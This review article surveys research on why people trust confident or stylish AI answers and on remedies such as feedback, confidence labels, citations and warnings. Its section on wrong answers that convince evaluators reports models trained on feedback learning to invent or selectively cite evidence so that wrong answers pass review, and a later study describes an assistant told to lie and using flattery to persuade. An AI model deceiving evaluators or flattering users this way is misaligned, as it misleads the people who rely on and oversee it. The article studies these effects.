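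The features that LMArena (now called Arena) lists for its adjustment don't include hedges or expressions of certainty, so a model could still gain votes by leaving out expressions of doubt. The adjustment can also remove too much, because longer answers may also be better. Arena acknowledges that its analysis of sentiment is observational and that positive answers may also differ from others in quality.

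Adjusting a ranking for style doesn't change the votes behind it, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still rewards style. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that some companies test models privately on Chatbot Arena and get more of its data than others, which lets them tailor their models to what its voters prefer.

### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether feedback training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge whether each story answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

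| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. Tone was not the main change, since the story model learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly.

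These results are weaker evidence about ordinary training than they first appear. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the reward models were not given the stories, so they could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. The language model was given such short extracts that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. With the full stories and a newer model, training with the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The paper corrected only this setting and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

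*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that leaving out the stories was realistic because people with little time can't check long documents either. This describes some rating work fairly, but a developer would normally try to give the model enough information to answer. The experiment shows what can happen when training rewards plausibility and the model lacks the information to answer correctly, but not how often this happens in commercial training. The critics accept that the general risk is real.

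### Whether models can word their uncertainty

Models might write confidently because they are confident. To check this, *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) asked 16 models each question repeatedly and treated agreement between the answers as a sign of confidence. Another model scored how decisive the wording was. A score of 1 means the wording matches the model's confidence perfectly, and a score of about 0.5 means the two are unrelated.

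Without special instructions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and the models often sounded almost completely decisive when they were very unsure. Simple requests to express uncertainty raised the averages to only 0.50 to 0.62, even with the best wording for each task. Longer prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence improved scores by up to 61%.

Readers could still learn to interpret a model that used hedges in its own consistent way, such as saying "perhaps" only when it was fairly sure. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency. They calculated a model's average confidence when it used each phrase in one task, then used that average to predict its confidence when it used the phrase again, in the same task or in others. For GPT-5, the prediction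 was off by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 within the same task and by 0.26 in other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 0.08 and 0.12, but the ranking of its phrases by confidence was only loosely consistent from task to task.

Much of the consistency they found came from whether the model hedged at all. When they excluded unhedged sentences, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash's rankings of phrases in different tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39. So whether a model hedges can be more informative than which hedge it chooses, although people respond very differently to "I'm pretty sure" and "I'm not sure". Both studies measured confidence by how consistent a model's answers were, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

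### Rewriting other people's claims

A model can also change how certain someone else's claim sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that mentioned a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding. A model's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

Language models rewrote 397 scientific findings in the style of a newspaper and paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original.

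| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
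| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

The Claude and Gemini models raised the stated certainty of scientific findings more often than they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 lowered it twice as often as it raised it. With radiology reports, every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to raise it. The open-weight models Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B changed the certainty of 49% and 38% of texts, respectively, on average across four tasks.

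To check the AI judge, the researchers had 129 people compare 240 pairs of texts by how certain they sounded. The judge's verdicts correlated better with the group's average (0.47) than a typical participant's did (0.34). But participants agreed only weakly with one another, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between the GPT models and the rest also needs to be confirmed with a judge from another company. The study measured how certain the texts sounded but did not test whether readers believed them more.

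News conventions may explain some of the changes, since journalists often drop hedges too, but human-written news reports of the same findings changed the certainty in only 24% of cases. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased radiology reports, 20% of the sentences were more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Telling models to preserve the meaning and certainty, and to add nothing unsupported, reduced the share of news rewrites with altered certainty from 64% to 42% on average. Increases and decreases in certainty then roughly balanced, but many individual claims were still stated with too much or too little certainty.

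Belem and colleagues did not establish why models do this. Preference training is one possible cause. Another is that models learn the habits of science journalism from the text they are first trained on. Researchers have directly measured the mismatch between wording and confidence in models released in 2025 and 2026, but most of the evidence that preference training causes it still comes from 2023 models.

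Newer evidence on the cause is mixed. *MetaFaith* tested one 2024 model, Tulu 3 8B, at three successive stages of training. Its score rose slightly with prompts that asked for uncertainty, from 0.52 to 0.53 and then 0.55, but stayed at about 0.4 without them. Later training may help a model to express doubt on request without making it do so unprompted. Caoui notes that developers now also use automatic checks to reward correct answers in mathematics and coding, which don't depend on whether a person likes the tone.

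## What helps people judge the content and not the style?

Even if developers train models to sound less sure, readers will still have to judge the answers. Researchers have tested several ways to help them, including feedback on past answers, confidence labels, links to sources and warnings about AI. A remedy works if it improves discernment, which is the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If it only makes people doubt everything a little more, they may end up trusting AI too little instead of too much.

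### Feedback on earlier answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn how reliable an assistant is. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and got about half of them right. One question was whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock into it from a floating canoe (it falls). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

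In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how many people then switched to the assistant's answer, so it measures truth judgements as a choice between two options.

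| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback | Assistant had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: people were unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: people were unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: people were sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: people were sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: people were sure, but half were wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

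With feedback, people followed an assistant that had been right four times in a row far more than one that had been wrong four times in a row. Without feedback, they followed the two about equally often. In the third experiment, people without feedback followed the wrong assistant more (48% against 38%), but that difference could be due to chance.

Feedback taught people which assistant to trust, but not which of its claims to trust. In the third experiment, the assistant's fifth answer was always false. People who had learned from feedback that the assistant was reliable accepted that answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for people who had talked to an equally reliable assistant without feedback. Feedback protected people from an assistant that kept making mistakes, but it seems to have made them more likely to believe a good assistant's first mistake.

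Feedback can still improve discernment when an assistant's record predicts its next answer. Suppose someone uses two assistants equally often, one always right and one always wrong, and accepts their answers at the rates found in the first two experiments. With feedback, this person accepts 95% of the right answers and 61% of the wrong ones, which gives a d' of 1.37. Without feedback, the figures are 90% and 89%, and d' is 0.06. But if both assistants were then right half the time, accepting each one's answers at the same rates as before would give a d' of zero, even with feedback.

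Participants sometimes noticed errors without acting on them. In the second experiment, they said the always-wrong assistant was wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally. In the first experiment, people who received feedback rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still switched to its answer.

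In everyday use, people rarely find out quickly whether a chatbot's answer is right, because they mostly ask about things they don't know. They could get this feedback by first asking questions whose answers they have looked up, though Jones and colleagues did not test this. Participants in their study had no money at stake and talked to the assistant for only a few minutes at a time, so people with more to lose might learn faster.

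### Bare answers, arguments and flattery

In the third experiment, some participants saw only a static hint, which gave the assistant's answer without reasons. They switched to the false answer on the fifth question 17% of the time, compared with 42% after a conversation. Feedback also affected how often people followed hints. They followed 25% of hints from a reliable assistant and 6% from an unreliable one, so people evidently don't need a conversation to learn a source's record.

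Bare answers have little persuasive style, but they also give readers nothing to evaluate. On the first four questions, when people who received no feedback disagreed with the assistant, those who discussed the question accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones (d' = 0.93). Those who saw a hint accepted 25% of true answers and 32% of false ones (d' = −0.21). This comparison is exploratory, and on the first question alone, discussion gave true answers no clear advantage. But the overall result fits Yoo, Kang and Oh's finding that sparse answers are hard to classify.

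Arguing for the truth made the assistant more persuasive mainly when people were already confident in their answer. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's track record didn't indicate whether it was right. It persuaded 81% of people when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. The estimated advantage of arguing for the truth was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% sure of their original answer and 17 points for people who were 90% sure.

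Most of that advantage came from people who were confidently right and resisted a false argument. People who were confidently wrong were almost as easy to correct as people who were unsure. But 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so feeling sure is a poor reason to resist an argument.

The researchers also used a language model to identify the tactics in 3,563 conversations. Flattery had the most consistent link with success. When the assistant flattered someone in its first message, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high. The analysis controlled for several features of the person's opening message, including whether it expressed disagreement, but the study did not assign flattery at random, so the assistant may have flattered people who already seemed receptive. Experiments that varied praise as part of a warm tone had mixed results.

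People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, while self-rated expertise in the subject made no detectable difference. This gives some support to the idea that careful thought reduces the effect of style. But it doesn't show that these people are better at telling true arguments from false ones, because they may resist both.

### Confidence labels

A chatbot's interface can display how confident the system is, separately from the tone of the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong. The wrong plant answer recommended watering every day, and the wrong medical answer gave five times the correct starting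 dose.

Some screenshots had a high- or low-confidence signal: a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble or a phrase such as "Plant experts agree". Others showed source icons or nothing extra. Participants rated the answer's credibility by scoring its accuracy from 1 to 5.

Belief averaged 3.77 for answers with a high-confidence signal and 3.62 for those with a low-confidence one. The difference between right and wrong answers was almost exactly the same, with averages of 3.77 and 3.62. The signal's effect did not measurably depend on whether the answer was right, so the signal changed how much people believed answers without helping them tell right from wrong ones.

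As with verbal hedges, the benefit depends on which answers carry the signals. If every right answer had a high-confidence signal and every wrong answer a low-confidence one, the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers would grow from about 0.15 to 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Even perfect labels would have only a modest effect, at least on people who glance at a single screenshot and have no decision to make.

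The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It fell most when the wrong answer had a high-confidence signal, perhaps partly because trust was higher to begin with. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious labels may be preferable because people lose so much trust after confident errors. Such labels would protect trust in the chatbot, but readers would also doubt more of its right answers.

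People also disagree about what a confidence label means. The researchers interviewed eight users, some of whom took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A label could discourage such a reader from doing the checking that would expose an error.

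### Links to sources

Sources can improve discernment, according to Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The main measure was agreement, meaning whether a person's final answer matched Theta's. Discernment (d') and response bias (c) can be calculated from the averages:

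| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.10 | −0.79 |

Discernment starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water (lungs do).

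Explanations mainly made people agree more, whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The 6-point rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = .002). Adding an explanation to the sources brought back much of the agreement with wrong answers.

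Even so, people who saw sources followed more than two thirds of the wrong answers. They opened a source in only about 28% of cases, and slightly less often when the answer also had an explanation. If the whole 10-point drop came from people who clicked, more than a third of those clicks must have changed someone's answer, so reading a source seems to work well when people do it.

Sources may impress even people who don't read them. Sources made people more confident in their final answers even when Theta was wrong (5.43 out of 7, against 4.92 without sources). Several participants said that links alone made an answer more credible.

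In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations, including irrelevant ones, affect trust. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some people got links from a web search about the answer, and others got links picked at random from other participants' questions.

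People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one. People hovered over a citation to see its address in under 10% of the answers with citations, and those who did tended to trust the answer less. Average trust was 7.55 when people had hovered over a random citation, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing the address may have removed the trust that the irrelevant link added, or people may have looked because they already doubted the answer.

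Ding and colleagues did not record whether the answers were right, so their study can't measure discernment, but it shows why the result for Theta is a best case. Theta's sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so clicking on them usually revealed when an answer was wrong. If a chatbot attaches a real but irrelevant link, only the minority who look at it can benefit, and the link gives everyone else another reason to believe the answer.

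Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and only 39 said they never verified answers. But someone who answered "sometimes" might open only one link in ten. The people the researchers interviewed preferred designs that quoted the relevant passage beside the claim, which would make checking easier. The large experiment tested only source icons, so it is unclear whether quotations improve discernment.

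### Contradictions that readers can see

A contradiction is one of the few signs of error that readers can find without outside knowledge. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. In one explanation, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers with contradictory explanations less often than wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation.

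None of Theta's 12 explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so in this set any answer whose explanation did was wrong, and readers were right to doubt it. Danry and colleagues found that invalid logic in an AI's explanations also weakened belief in some false headlines.

Looking for contradictions would have missed nine of the 12 wrong explanations, which were consistent. Readers who learn to look for contradictions could come to trust consistent errors more, as people seem to trust unhedged errors more once a model has started to hedge. Kim and colleagues found the contradictions in Theta's answers rather than planting them, so something else about those three questions may have made people doubtful. They propose highlighting inconsistencies for readers, which could help when conflicting statements are far apart in a long answer. The software would have to avoid flagging sound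 answers too.

### Warnings about AI

Educating people about AI with a general warning can make them doubt everything. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a short video explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation, with a fake story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes as the example. A second group watched a short video about how the same tools can make art, including a poem about a car made of potatoes. A third group saw no video.

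Participants then judged whether the events in eight news items had really happened. Four items were genuine, and four were false ones the researchers had made with AI. The disinformation video raised the odds of calling an item fake by 16%, about equally for genuine and false items. Discernment was barely higher after the disinformation video (0.14) than in the group without a video (0.12), and both scores were close to guessing.

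If people would otherwise call an item fake half of the time, the video raises that rate by about 4 percentage points. If 900 of 1,000 such items were true, the video would make people reject about 33 more true items and only 4 more false ones. The video would help if most of the items were false.

The shift towards doubt is uncertain. When the researchers calculated response bias for each person, the three groups did not differ significantly (p = .117). The significant result came from an analysis that treated each person's eight judgements as independent, which can make an effect look more certain than it is. The art video's effect was not significant, but it did not differ significantly from the disinformation video's effect either, so the warning may not have caused the shift.

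These videos gave no advice on how to spot a false story, so their results don't show that education in general fails. Tulin and colleagues note that some earlier interventions did help people tell true news from false, by lowering belief in false news more than belief in true news. Their participants also judged headlines with pictures, some of which looked fake or real for reasons unrelated to wording. Unlike these videos, a lesson about AI answers could teach readers to open a source or compare the figures in an answer.

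### What people question in real conversations

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves which answers to question. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 AI answers and the users' next messages, from two large collections of conversations recorded between 2023 and 2025. A language model classified each reply. Of the 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer, while the rest showed no visible doubt.

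Of those answers, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, as the persuasive answer about Venus does with "Astronomers have measured it". Only 1.33% contained a web address. The real difference is probably smaller, because the software that detected appeals to authority was right only about two thirds of the time in a small check, and some links were missing from the records. After a rough correction for the software's errors, appeals to authority were still about 16 times as common as web addresses.

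Uncertain wording made little difference to what users did. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to ask for support and 4% more likely to dispute it, relative to accepting it. Answers with links also drew more questions and objections than other answers. Users may have opened the links and found problems, or chatbots may give links more often on disputed subjects.

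Features of the answer predicted the user's reaction only slightly better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5). The topic, the kind of request and the stage of the conversation predicted it slightly better, at 0.59. The amount of questioning also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers. When people used a warm chatbot, how much they checked also depended mostly on personal habit.

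The records don't include what users looked up elsewhere, so someone who continued without questioning an answer may have checked it first. Many of the visible checks were also weak, because asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" only brings another answer from the same system. Biswas and Lin also didn't establish which answers were wrong. People who question 29% of answers at random catch 29% of the errors and spend the rest of their effort on correct answers. Fact-checking a sample of the answers would show whether users question wrong answers more often than correct ones, and whether an appeal to authority makes them less likely to question the wrong ones.
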